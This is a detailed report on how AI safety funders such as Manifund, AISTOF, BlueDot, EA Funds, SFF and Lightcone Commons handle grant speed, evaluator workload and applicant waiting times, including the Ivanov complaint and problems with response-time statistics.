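At the launch, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient. In 2025, Manifund said it could pay within days of a regrantor's recommendation. Neither figure is a measured average, and neither includes the time an applicant spends finding an interested regrantor. In one fast case, the AI researcher Ethan Perez told the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner that projects Perez was mentoring were short of money for computing, and Aschenbrenner recommended $200,000 within a couple of days. He added another $200,000 two months later, after seeing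 the projects' progress.

Other money moved slowly because the regrantors were busy. An anonymous donor had picked five well-known people for the largest budgets, about $400,000 each. Except for Evan Hubinger, who made nine grants, they were less active than Manifund had hoped. Manifund thought this was too little money to justify much of their time. Until the last weeks of December, much of it looked likely to go unspent. Then the regrantors submitted a rush of recommendations for more than Manifund had budgeted, and it had to refuse two that it would have approved at another time. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared at the end of the year.

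A regrantor can take months to pick up a good project without missing any deadline, so projects may wait a long time even when decisions are quick.

Commenters on the launch announcement discussed the loss of second opinions. Ozzie Gooen, who had first-hand experience of the LTFF's voting system, thought he made better grants as part of a team. Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen replied that teamwork has drawbacks too. He leaned towards speed for grants under about $20,000 and thought votes made sense above perhaps $100,000. Yet regrantors with $400,000 budgets could spend the whole sum on one project, as Aschenbrenner did.

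Publishing every grant partly made up for this. Other regrantors could comment on a project or add money of their own, as three did after Hubinger put $100,000 into Timaeus, a new AI safety research group. Outsiders could also object. One commenter complained that Chen's wife, who worked full-time on the site, had a $50,000 budget despite having little experience. Chen replied that they both needed to make grants to build a good tool for regrantors, and he invited readers to judge her grants. A committee that met in private might have avoided this argument, but readers could not have checked the arrangement.

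The evidence is mixed on how much regrantors relied on people they already knew. Hubinger funded Timaeus, one of whose founders he had mentored, and Adam Gleave gave $10,500 to a researcher he had mentored and still worked with. These existing relationships made the grants quick to evaluate, but they were also what worried Kagan at the LTFF. Joel Becker had expected his wide network to be his main advantage, but wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that it had been largely unimportant to the grants he made. Anyone could post a project on the site, and Chen spent half his budget on projects he found there. One was Neuronpedia, which received its first funding, $2,500, and went on to build tools that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the internals of AI models. About 40 small donors also gave a total of $95,000 to some of the 150 projects posted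 in 2023.

In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues for using regrantors even when full-time grantmakers are available. Every grantmaker knows only part of the field, so many people's first $100,000 of grants should do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Manifund also thinks it is easier to hand out more budgets than to hire and manage more staff.

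Manifund's main example is Timaeus. Four regrantors gave the group $143,000 in August 2023, and it later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that the early stake had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had spent in total. This shows that part-time regrantors can spot an excellent project early. It is weaker evidence about the average regrant, because Manifund chose the example while raising money and measured success by what a later funder paid. It is also little evidence that speed mattered, since a slower funder might have backed Timaeus too.

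### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors under one manager, JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* gives its start date as September 2023, the month of the argument over the LTFF's response times. The timing may be a coincidence, since AISTOF describes its purpose as catching opportunities in a fast-changing field and does not mention other funders' delays.

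Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* calls the fund "structured to be fast". The fund has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. The 46 that went through Manifund from 2024 onwards average $100,000, nearly three times the LTFF's average in the year to March 2023. But Manifund's *@JueYan* also lists small, urgent grants, such as visa fees for an American researcher and $13,000 to help a doctoral student move to Britain for a temporary government job. A committee that met every few months could easily have decided on both too late.

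AISTOF saved time by having no application form. According to a draft by Manifold Markets (2025), since marked as out of date, JueYan Zhang approaches people about funding, or they approach him. A directory of AI safety funders still listed AISTOF as closed to applications in early 2026. Having no form spares Zhang the hundreds of unsuitable proposals that took up the LTFF managers' time, and nobody waits in a queue. It also makes AISTOF the hardest of these programmes for a stranger to reach. People who don't know that the fund exists, or how to get an introduction, are never refused and aren't counted in any figure for response times.

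The fund also depends heavily on one person, JueYan Zhang. He is a speculation grantor for SFF, chairs the investment committee at the charity Founders Pledge and sits on several boards. These roles presumably bring him many of his leads. They also give him a say at more than one funder, so a project he dislikes may get fewer independent opinions than there are funds.

### BlueDot's Rapid Grants

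BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began its quick grants as a service to its own students. In the 2024 version, only people currently taking or teaching a course could apply. In *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, BlueDot promised a form that took under 15 minutes and said it aimed to reply within two working days. Recipients spent their own money first and claimed it back. The grants were meant to help people finish course projects, and nothing in the scheme's rules suggests that BlueDot was responding to the LTFF's delays.

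In 2026, BlueDot Impact reported that it had made 77 grants over a few months, totalling a little over $50,000. The grants averaged about $650 and mostly paid for computing and access to AI models. Evaluators can decide such small requests quickly because a mistake costs little. If an evaluator's time is worth $100 an hour, five hours of vetting would cost $500, most of the average grant. BlueDot then raised the ceiling to $10,000, opened the scheme to events and other projects, and set a target of about five working days for decisions. For requests above $5,000, it might hold a short call with the applicant.

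By late November 2026 the ceiling had doubled again, to $20,000, and the total had reached $4.3 million across 1,362 grants. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* gives an average decision time of five days, and BlueDot is the only one of these AI safety programmes with a published average. With an average that low, only a few applicants can have waited long. BlueDot has kept up this pace while making far more grants a year than the LTFF ever did.

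The average Rapid Grant is still about $3,200, less than a tenth of the LTFF's average. Applicants no longer need to have taken a BlueDot course, but BlueDot tells them that participants, facilitators and active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community are more likely to succeed. This preference probably speeds up decisions, because BlueDot has already seen how people work during the weeks they spend on its courses, whereas it has to judge a stranger from a 15-minute form.

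BlueDot Impact takes longer to decide on larger grants. It tells applicants for its media and seed grants, which run from $20,000 to $200,000, to expect a decision in about four weeks. That is almost exactly the LTFF's median response time, for grants of a similar size or somewhat larger.

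## 2023 and 2024: what waiting cost applicants, and how waits were measured

Applicants may turn down work or live on savings while they wait for a late decision, though the delay does little harm to the funder. The most detailed public account of such a wait is *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2024) by Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who mainly treats people in the effective altruism movement. He wrote that he applied for a small grant in October 2023 and still had no final decision the following March.

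### Ivanov's application

Some of the people Ivanov wanted to help could not afford therapy, so he asked the EA Infrastructure Fund to pay for free sessions. He applied on 20 October and gave 24 November as a hard deadline. The fund replied automatically that it expected to decide by then. A therapist can't suddenly stop seeing existing clients, so he paused taking new ones to leave room in case the grant came through.

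Ivanov's deadline passed without an answer. On 5 December, Parikh, the fund's acting chair, apologised and assured him of an update within a few days, but none came. On 18 December, Parikh wrote that he expected a decision that week, but again none came. On 30 January, Parikh wrote that the fund was interested in making a grant on slightly different terms, which lawyers would have to review. Ivanov took this as a yes. He stopped taking new clients completely and made promises to other people that depended on the money. On 23 February, he learned that the lawyers had still not settled whether the fund could pay him at all, and that he would hear more within two weeks. He published his complaint on 8 March, when the two weeks ran out. He had waited 140 days, 105 of them past his deadline.

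By then he had sent 35 emails to three fund managers. He wrote that the wait had cost him income, damaged his reputation and affected his mental health, though he gave no figures and nobody has checked the losses. He accepted that he might have relied too much on the grant.

Parikh replied that he was very sorry and that many of the errors were his own. He thought he had given a target for when he would respond, not a promise, but he took the blame for not making that clear. Grants for mental health support were legally difficult because the charity had to show that they benefited the public. By his account, the fund had rejected the original application at the end of January and then looked for another arrangement it could defend. He had not realised that Ivanov had stopped taking clients. He later added that he had not been the manager in charge of the application and that Ivanov's account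 was inaccurate. In hindsight, he thought a plain rejection would have been better, even if it had made funding less likely.

Tom Barnes, the manager in charge, also apologised. He had reached an initial decision on 20 November, four days before the deadline, and a final recommendation on 30 November. Evaluation therefore took 41 of the 140 days. Most of the wait came afterwards, while Parikh consulted lawyers and looked for a version of the grant that the charity could make, so more evaluators alone would not have shortened it much. Parikh had not evaluated the application, but he was acting chair and had written the emails that Ivanov relied on. A clear rejection in January would have let Ivanov fill his practice again.

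In summer 2023 the fund had five part-time managers. It lost two when it became more independent of Open Philanthropy, and by late 2023 only Barnes, working part-time, and Parikh were left. Barnes said he would be surprised if the fund had run on more than about 0.25 FTE (ten hours a week) over the previous three months. If applications kept arriving at the 2023 rate of about 41 a month, the managers had roughly one hour for each, including all correspondence. Reading and answering 35 emails at five minutes each would take almost three hours, so one neglected application could use up the time for three others.

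The managers had been short of time even before the team shrank to two. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*, reported a July 2023 grant of about $16,000 to a doctor who wanted to change careers. The managers had not had time to check some of the doctor's plans and connections thoroughly.

### Other applicants' experiences

Several people replied to Ivanov with similar stories. One had waited four months for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which did not answer emails in the meantime. Another had waited almost three months for the EA Infrastructure Fund and got no reply to two emails over more than a month. The fund then asked them for information that was already in their application, which was less than a dozen sentences long. A third knew of two applications from 2023 that had succeeded only after severe delays and poor communication.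 A fourth complained of factual errors in the fund's feedback, which Parikh denied making.

Others were more sympathetic to the fund. One successful applicant had found a long wait stressful, but thought it seemed to be due to overworked people in a difficult legal situation. This applicant did not consider a few months unreasonable in itself, but objected that the application form had suggested a much faster answer. Another commenter had recently had good experiences with the fund. A third thought Ivanov's frequent emails would put any funder off, and suggested that a delay is sometimes a polite way of refusing. If funders do refuse people this way, it harms applicants, who keep their plans open for a project that has no chance of funding.

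Parikh said applicants had caused some of the delays. Some took weeks to answer short questions, and others received money elsewhere without telling the fund, so their requests seemed more urgent than they were.

People with a grievance were more likely to join this discussion, so it is poor evidence of how common long waits were. It is more useful for showing what applicants can lose. Applicants spend time applying, give up income and other jobs, make plans based on unclear signals, and sometimes abandon a project or never start it.

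### Time spent applying

Researchers have measured the time spent on applications mostly at government science funders, where it is large. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed people who applied to, reviewed for or sat on panels at two British research councils. Applicants spent a median of 15 days on a proposal, and lead applicants a median of 25. Preparing and judging one application cost about 3 percent of the sum requested. Because only 23 percent of applications succeeded, the total cost came to about 13 percent of the money awarded, and applicants bore 89 percent of it. Only 11 percent of those surveyed responded, and people who found the process burdensome may have been more likely to respond. Still, 85 percent of applicants said that applying had helped them develop new collaborations.

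In *Can't We Do Better?*, Schweiger (2023) found higher figures for energy research in Austria. A new proposal took about 50 working days across the applicant's organisation, and about one in six succeeded, so applicants spent about 300 working days per grant. For *To Apply or Not to Apply*, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists, whose average proposal took 116 hours of the lead researcher's time and 55 hours of a colleague's. The time they spent on a proposal was unrelated to whether it won funding, so extra effort may not improve a proposal's chances.

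A shorter form saves applicants time, but low success rates can cancel much of that saving. *Streamlined research funding* describes four funding rounds in which an Australian health research centre asked for short proposals and answered within six to eight weeks.

That evaluation gives a median of four or five days per proposal, far less than in Britain or Austria. But the centre funded only 21 of 228 eligible applications. If all 228 took about seven days on average, applicants spent nearly 80 days of work for each grant.

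EA Funds' short form required much less, and in 2023 the LTFF received fewer than five applications for each grant it made. Even if every applicant spent a full day on the form, their combined effort would be less than a week of work per grant. For most of its applicants, waiting was probably a greater burden than applying.

### Income and jobs forgone

The best evidence on how funding gaps affect people's careers comes from American university labs. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax and earnings records to follow staff whose lab had a major NIH grant due for renewal. The NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, but in more than a fifth of cases the money came over 30 days late. The researchers compared staff in these labs with staff in labs that had no gap, before and after the old grant ran out. Because every grant was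 renewed, the comparison separates the effect of delay from that of rejection.

In labs that relied on a single grant of this kind, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 percent. About half of these people appear to have left the country permanently. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than those whose funding had continued. Students and postdoctoral researchers suffered most, while faculty kept their jobs. One lab head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken a new job before the money arrived.

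Labs with several such grants showed no effect, presumably because they could pay people from another grant. An independent researcher living on one LTFF grant is more like a lab with a single grant, but without a university's support. The percentages may not apply to the fund's applicants, because many of them had other jobs or were asking for their first grant, and so had no existing funding to lose.

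Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of 30 to 90 days. If the same is true of independent researchers, shortening a gap from four months to two would help less than preventing it. One person who had lived on such grants proposed bridge loans, or grants large enough to cover delays. This grantee explained that under the existing system, someone with a one-year grant had to apply for the next one after about six months and needed results to show by then.

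Another commenter on Ivanov's post advised applicants to protect themselves by saving 12 months' living costs and adding about six months' worth to their requested budget. For example, a researcher who needs $60,000 for a year's work and spends $4,000 a month would ask for $84,000. The commenter doubted that asking for 30 or 40 percent more would hurt an applicant's chances much. But if everyone asked for 40 percent more, a fund with a fixed budget could support 29 percent fewer people. The advice is also hardest to follow for people early in their careers, who are less likely to have a year's savings.

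### Plans made on unclear signals

Ivanov and his critics disagreed about how much an applicant may infer from a funder's emails. Bellamy, one of the critics, argued that saying you expect to do something is not a promise to do it, and that Ivanov had been imprudent to rearrange his life around a pending application. This is a fair point about the automatic reply. But on 5 December, according to the passage Ivanov quoted, Parikh wrote that "we will provide you with an update within the next few days", which most readers would take as a commitment.

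Even a predicted date can mislead applicants. Another reader noted that people told to expect a decision within a week often assume they are almost certain to have it within three. They may also be reluctant to pester the person who controls their grant. If a lawyer might need a month, the funder should say so. One experienced applicant had learned to double any date given by an effective altruism organisation and treat the result as the minimum.

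The 30 January email harmed Ivanov the most. A commenter compared it to a university department expressing interest in hiring a professor, and said the professor would be foolish to resign from another post before signing a contract. Someone else replied that Ivanov had faced a hard choice, because if he kept his practice full and the grant came through, he would have to drop patients or delay the project. The reply added that grantees often feel obliged to start at once.

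The first commenter answered that academics commonly start six months or more after winning a grant, and suggested that applicants propose a start date some months after approval. This would have let Ivanov keep taking clients at no cost to the fund, but it would not have helped someone who needed the grant to pay next month's rent.

### Projects abandoned or never started

Hepburn's organisation AISS ran out of money while it waited for a decision from the LTFF. By the time Hepburn announced he was giving up, he no longer wanted to run it even with full funding. A few days later he learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was short of money. He thought better communication would greatly improve applicants' experience, however long decisions took, and would be easier to achieve than faster decisions.

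Nobody has counted such cases. Parikh said that applicants to EA Funds rarely withdrew, and guessed that slowness explained at most 5 percent of withdrawals, but the platform did not track why people withdrew. Someone who takes another job may never tell the fund. A reputation for slowness may also discourage people from applying, and they would not appear in the fund's records.

### What the early 2024 figures left out

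In the discussion of Ivanov's complaint, Parikh published response times across all of EA Funds. For people who had applied in the previous 90 days, the median was 20 days and the mean was 25. This looked much better than the LTFF's earlier median of 29 days and mean of 54, which Bergal reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

Figures that cover only recent applicants leave out the longest waits. Suppose a fund decides eight applications in 20 days and two in 120. The median wait is 20 days and the mean is 40. But nobody who applied in the last 30 days can have waited longer than that, so the average for this group cannot exceed 30 days, however slow the fund is. Ivanov had applied 140 days before he complained, so his application was too old to be included in any of Parikh's figures.

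The reported waits also depend on how open applications are counted. Parikh had included them, and a reader asked whether he had treated them as if they had closed on the day he counted them. If he had, an application made ten days earlier would count as a ten-day wait, even if the decision was still months away. If applications arrived at a steady rate, this method would have given the imaginary fund almost the same figures as EA Funds.

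| Applications included | EA Funds: mean and median days | Imaginary fund: mean and median days |
|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days | 14 and 15 | 14 and 15 |
| Last 60 days | 23 and 20 | 19 and 20 |
| Last 90 days | 25 and 20 | 23 and 20 |
| All, once decided | not given | 40 and 20 |

Other patterns of waiting could produce the same numbers, so the match does not prove that EA Funds' average was 40 days, but some separate evidence supports a figure of that size. The EA Infrastructure Fund's average response time from June 2023 to March 2024 was 42 days, with a median of 27, according to *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*. Parikh mentioned that the LTFF had more than 100 applications open. The fund was receiving about 75 a month, which at a steady rate implies an average wait of at least 40 days, unless some of the open applications were already approved and awaiting payment.

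Parikh found that counting only closed applications, or only open ones, changed his figures by no more than ten days. That is not very reassuring, because the same check would change the imaginary fund's figures by less than seven days. He also recalled getting similar results when he counted applications decided in the last 30 days, regardless of when they had arrived. This is a much better test, and it would give the correct mean of 40 days for the imaginary fund. If Parikh remembered correctly, the average wait was probably closer to 25 days than to 40, but he was not certain and said he would try to recheck.

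The EA Infrastructure Fund's median turnaround was 57 days for grants it paid out, about twice its median for all applications. Some of the difference may be time spent on payment.

Withdrawals can distort the averages as well. Suppose nine applicants get a decision after 20 days, and a tenth, who would have had to wait 150, gives up after 60. If the fund counts the withdrawal as a decision, the mean is 24 days, when it would have been 33 had the tenth applicant waited. Leaving that applicant out lowers the mean further, to 20, so it is better for a fund to report withdrawals separately. Parikh estimated that excluding them would lower his figures by less than a day, which is plausible if few people told the fund they were withdrawing.

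### Better ways to report waits

The applicant who had waited four months for the LTFF proposed a more informative set of statistics. The fund would count only applications at least three months old and state what share still had no answer. It would also say whether it had included quick rejections and give several percentiles, such as the 95th, the wait that 95 percent of applicants do not exceed. The applicant thought updating these figures every year or two would be enough. Parikh thought the approach reasonable and planned to put some statistics on the site, but would not commit to this approach because keeping the figures up to date could take a lot of work.

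For the imaginary fund, the 50th percentile is 20 days and the 95th is 120, so applicants would know to prepare for a four-month wait. The percentiles would be even more useful to someone who had already waited three weeks. If they knew only that the fund usually answers in 20 days, they would expect a decision any day, when it is actually more than three months away.

Parikh also shared average scores from an anonymous feedback form. Applicants rated the application process 4.67 out of 5, the processing time 4.58, the evaluation time 4.3 and communication with evaluators 4.7. He did not know what share of applicants had filled in the form. EA Funds had asked for feedback in at least one rejection email, and if it normally asked at that point, people still waiting had not yet had a chance to answer. High averages can also hide a few very unhappy applicants, since nine scores of 5 and one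 of 1 average 4.6. Parikh thought that a few very long waits made the experience much worse, and that missed emails and misunderstandings caused most of the bad experiences.

One reader suggested that every two weeks someone at the fund review all applications older than about twice the median, check that none were stuck, and make sure the applicants had up-to-date information. With a median of 20 days, Ivanov's application would have qualified on 29 November and come up for review about seven times before he published his complaint. Parikh replied that EA Funds already had a few such processes, and that most long delays had unrelated causes, such as a complicated legal issue or a fault in the application-tracking software.

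## 2026: overloaded evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected each evaluator in its 2026 round to spend about 30 hours evaluating. The round had more than 200 applications, so an even split would have given each one about nine minutes. At 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read about 2,250 words in that time, leaving no time to question the applicant or check a claim.

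The figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and was evaluating for SFF for the fourth time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in mind at once, even with extensive notes, and that "the process was clearly breaking down". He also announced that he would evaluate for Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Oliver Habryka had designed partly to avoid this problem.

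### Twelve evaluators, 200 applications

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) main round had 12 evaluators, six in a general track and three in each of two tracks on freedom and fairness. It planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million of Jaan Tallinn's money. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists 12 evaluators for the previous year. The number of proposals had meanwhile risen from about 120 to about 200. Dividing evaluation time evenly in 2025 would have allowed 15 minutes per proposal.

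SFF asked evaluators to skim every proposal and form an opinion on at least 50, rather than divide their time evenly. For the first skim, they had one hour to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score their interest from 0 to 4, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. If the skim had taken only that hour, and meetings had taken no time, they could have spent 35 minutes on each of 50 proposals. Twelve evaluators with 50 opinions each would have produced an average of three opinions per application, more than most applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) got in 2023.

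But the 12 evaluators' nominal hours total only 360, or 1.8 per application. The LTFF's managers had about 2.9 hours per application in early 2023, when they were missing their deadlines, and the LTFF's grants were usually much smaller.

In practice the evaluators worked longer. Mowshowitz had always spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more. He already knew the process and many of the applicants, but still felt very short of time. He found it strange that in a 30-hour task he might allocate as much money as he would earn in his life. If all 12 evaluators had worked 90 hours, each could have spent 27 minutes on every application, for a combined 5.4 hours per application.

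### Zack's criticism

The most detailed complaint came from another evaluator, whom Mowshowitz calls Zack. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zack wrote that the required tasks alone took much more than 30 hours. He thought he could have made good recommendations in that time if he had been free to choose how to use it. Evaluators also had a reason to work longer, because SFF's funder decides at the end how much money each evaluator's recommendations will direct, and tends to let those who have put in more work direct more.

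Most of the evaluators had never done the job before and received little training. Zack thought some of them misunderstood the curves they drew to show how much they valued further money for each project. One experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until Zack objected and the colleague changed them. An evaluator who thought they might be this colleague said the figures had made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the post.

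Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, which operates the process, corrected several details. Evaluators had used a software feature to divide up the proposals for closer study. Apart from about 80 more proposals to skim, the required workload was the same as in 2025. Skimming 80 more would take under half an hour at the intended speed, but 2 hours and 40 minutes at a more realistic two minutes each.

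The corrections don't address the complaint about hours. Mowshowitz still had a positive view of SFF overall but thought Zack's specific criticisms were valid, so three of the 12 evaluators agreed on much of the problem. The other nine may have been happier, although Zack predicted that most of his colleagues in the general track would report a bad experience. Even Zack rated the funding decisions as moderately good, and guessed that they achieved more than half of what a better system could have with the same budget.

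Zack wanted shorter applications that evaluators would actually read. Ethan replied that a shorter form would attract more low-effort submissions, which would compete with the careful ones for attention. Both effects are plausible. If halving the length doubled the number of applications, evaluators would have just as much to read, and the change would only save applicants some work.

### The filter before the round

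The 200 applications had already passed a first selection. Applicants are guaranteed a place in the round only if they first receive a speculation grant, which a single speculator makes from a personal budget. They automatically request one when they submit the main application form. In 2026 speculators had until 6 May, two weeks after the application deadline, to approve requests.

This filter is lenient in that a project needs the support of only one of roughly 40 speculators. But a request that no speculator takes up fails, whether they all disliked it or never read it. Unfamiliar applicants and projects in fields that few speculators follow are the most likely to be overlooked.

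The filter may also suit urgent projects better than ones that can wait. Zack complained that applicants had to explain why they needed money quickly even if they didn't need it quickly. Ethan pointed out that the question was optional. But an applicant who leaves it blank still needs a speculator to spend part of a limited budget on a project that could wait.

An application without a speculation grant can still be considered if an evaluator whitelists it, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes this as rare. In the comments on *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), the post that launched the new platform, someone familiar with SFF's process recalled that an evaluator who whitelists an application must also evaluate it, which would add to the workload of someone already short of time.

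SFF reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This percentage covers only applications that reached the evaluators, so it does not show how many applications the filter removed or how good the removed applications were.

### AI summaries and suggestions

SFF's evaluators often used AI summaries, which Zack considered a poor substitute for reading shorter applications. Mowshowitz thought the AI tools had helped a lot. He saw big gains from improvements that SFF made during the round, and expected further gains from better software and more human assistance.

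The software also used AI to compare each evaluator's notes with a checklist of seven features that had made earlier notes useful, and to suggest improvements. A person who worked on the process said this was one of perhaps five to ten uses of AI that year and was meant as a nudge, but Habryka had heard from a recent evaluator that the checklist was a required rubric. An evaluator with nine minutes per application may not have had time to find out which instructions were optional.

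Summaries help most when evaluators use them to decide what to read in full. They are riskier as the basis for a final judgement, since an evaluator who reads only the summary cannot notice what it has left out. If several evaluators read the same summary, they can all miss the same point, so their opinions are less informative than if each had read the full application. Neither Zack nor Mowshowitz compared decisions based on summaries with decisions based on full applications. SFF could easily do so by giving some evaluators only the summary of a proposal and others the full text, then comparing their scores.

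Lightcone Commons gives each evaluator AI tools and a generous allowance for running AI models, and lets them decide how to use both. Evaluators who use different methods should be less likely to make the same mistakes, though funders may find it harder to tell how carefully each one has read the applications. The platform also attaches to each application a score from Pangram, which detects AI-written text.

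### How Lightcone Commons works

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses the same basic method as SFF but is open to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. For the first round, Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others gave as much. The tentative list of other funders totaled about $14 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and about $2 million from the LTFF.

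Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they should receive money. Funders can rank projects too, or rank the evaluators whose choices they want to follow. Suppose one evaluator is directing $2 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to receive $300,000. The software splits the money in proportion to their budgets, so $200,000 comes from the first and $100,000 from the second.

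Evaluators do not have to read everything or attend meetings. Mowshowitz planned to ignore applications outside his main areas of interest by default. Habryka estimated that a new evaluator would need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started, and then 20 to 30 hours per round. With a round every three months, the ongoing work averages about two hours a week.

The seven confirmed evaluators for the first round included Habryka, Mowshowitz, Caleb Parikh of the LTFF, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most had demanding work elsewhere. In July, Mowshowitz was planning a new edition of his annual guide to charities, but by 1 December he had not had time for it, as he told readers in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

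Applicants have only four sections to complete and can edit their answers after submitting them. Individuals can apply, and the platform will provide a charitable sponsor if their work qualifies, whereas SFF requires them to find one first. Some people did not need to apply because Habryka imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and emailed the applicants instructions for editing them. Through Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, one application goes to both a specialised fund and the general round.

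Sharing saves applicants from rewriting the same proposal for several funders, but it also exposes them to more people. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders, evaluators and people who make direct grants can see an application by default. They can show it to outsiders for advice and publicly reveal that someone applied. Future evaluators will also be able to see colleagues' earlier comments, if those colleagues shared them widely. That would provide some of the institutional memory that Zack found lacking at SFF, but one evaluator's mistaken criticism could hurt an applicant's chances in later rounds.

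### The 2 percent fee

Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct, and Lightcone Commons charges another 3 percent. If funders let an evaluator direct $2 million, the evaluator earns $40,000 and the platform $60,000, so the funders pay $2.1 million in total. The platform reduces both fees for very large funders.

| Money directed | Evaluator's fee | Hourly pay for 80 hours' work | Hourly pay for 200 hours' work |
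|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $4,000 | $50 | $20 |
| $1 million | $20,000 | $250 | $100 |
| $2 million | $40,000 | $500 | $200 |
| $5 million | $100,000 | $1,250 | $500 |

The LTFF's managers could charge $40 an hour, and Lightspeed Grants paid its evaluators $20,000. A successful evaluator at Lightcone Commons can earn far more than either group, which should help the platform recruit busy people, but one whom few funders trust could earn very little for the same work.

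Funders decide whom to follow by reading the evaluators' explanations and watching their debates, so evaluators have a financial reason to explain their choices. The LTFF's managers had no such incentive, and largely stopped writing explanations when the number of applications grew. But funders may also favor evaluators who are famous or already agree with them. An evaluator who admits that the second million dollars would do little good would also lose $20,000 in fees.

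The fee gives evaluators little reason to study small grants. Suppose an evaluator directs $2 million and spends five hours on each grant. Four grants of $500,000 would take 20 hours and 100 grants of $20,000 would take 500 hours, but the fee would be $40,000 either way. Habryka wrote in the launch post that many of the most effective grants are small, but evaluators who look for them will earn less per hour.

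The division of costs also tempts evaluators to leave projects for others to fund. In the example of the $300,000 project, the first evaluator could leave it off the list and let the second pay for all of it. The first would then have $200,000 more for other favourites and would earn the same fee. Mowshowitz acknowledged that participants could game the system somewhat, but thought others would easily notice. Seven evaluators who know each other are more likely to notice than a much larger group would be.

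The platform's own 3 percent could cover the kind of running costs that kept Lightspeed Grants from returning. One $20 million round would bring in $600,000 before discounts, more than Habryka had thought Lightspeed needed for a year. However, running four rounds a year will also cost more.

### Applications that no evaluator chooses

Lightcone Commons lets applications enter a round without a speculation grant. Its staff read every application on arrival, give it several ratings from one to five stars, and label its subject. After that, no evaluator has to open it. If none does, and no funder or direct grantor picks it independently, the applicant gets no money.

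An application is less likely to be overlooked during the round at SFF than at Lightcone Commons, because every SFF evaluator is supposed to skim it and Habryka believes at least one investigates it. SFF applicants are therefore more likely to be overlooked before the round than during it, while the reverse is true at Lightcone Commons.

More applications go unread when evaluators choose the same ones. Suppose seven evaluators each read 100 of 400 applications. If they picked at random, about 53 applications would go unread. If they all relied on the staff's star ratings and read the same top 100, 300 would go unread. Real choices will fall between these two cases, and applications outside the evaluators' shared interests are the most likely to be missed.

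A reader asked Habryka whether the staff would in effect judge applications before the evaluators did, steering money by their own criteria. The staff's ratings could have this effect even if nobody intends it, because an evaluator with 25 hours and hundreds of applications will naturally start with the highest-rated. Evaluators could limit the staff's influence by each reading a few low-rated applications chosen at random. If they found good projects among these, they would know that the ratings were missing some.

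### Waiting times and the first round

SFF's main round runs once a year, and applicants wait about five months from the deadline for a decision. Someone ready to apply on a random day would wait about 11 months on average, including the wait for the deadline. Some applicants get a speculation grant sooner. Ethan said that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

Lightcone Commons planned a round every three months, with applications closing two months before decisions. A reader of the launch post calculated that applicants would wait two to five months, or three and a half on average, and thought this was too slow. Habryka replied that only the first round needed such an early cutoff and that the average wait would later be about two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and make decisions in two to three weeks.

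For urgent cases, funders can give individuals a budget for direct grants. These work much like SFF's speculation grants, except that the first money the project is awarded in the next round repays the grantor's budget. Habryka wanted most successful applicants to eventually get some money this way within one or two weeks, but expected few direct grants in the first round.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka promised recommendations by about 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* said the grants had been decided and pointed visitors to a report on what the round had funded. The decisions were at most about three weeks late.

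Applicants may get their money a month later than promised, even from funders who follow the rules. Habryka told applicants to expect it within a month of the recommendations, but he gave funders two months to send it and said that those who missed this deadline would be excluded from future rounds.

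## 2025 and 2026: the Long-Term Future Fund closes and a full-time team takes over

In the spring of 2025, EA Funds had an eight-figure turnover and two full-time employees. Most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. Its legal host, Effective Ventures, was winding down, so EA Funds had to become independent or join another organisation. On 30 April, calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025) announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds would rejoin the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), from which it had separated in 2020. Caleb Parikh (calebp) ran EA Funds, Zachary Robinson was CEA's chief executive, and Oscar Howie was CEA's chief of staff.

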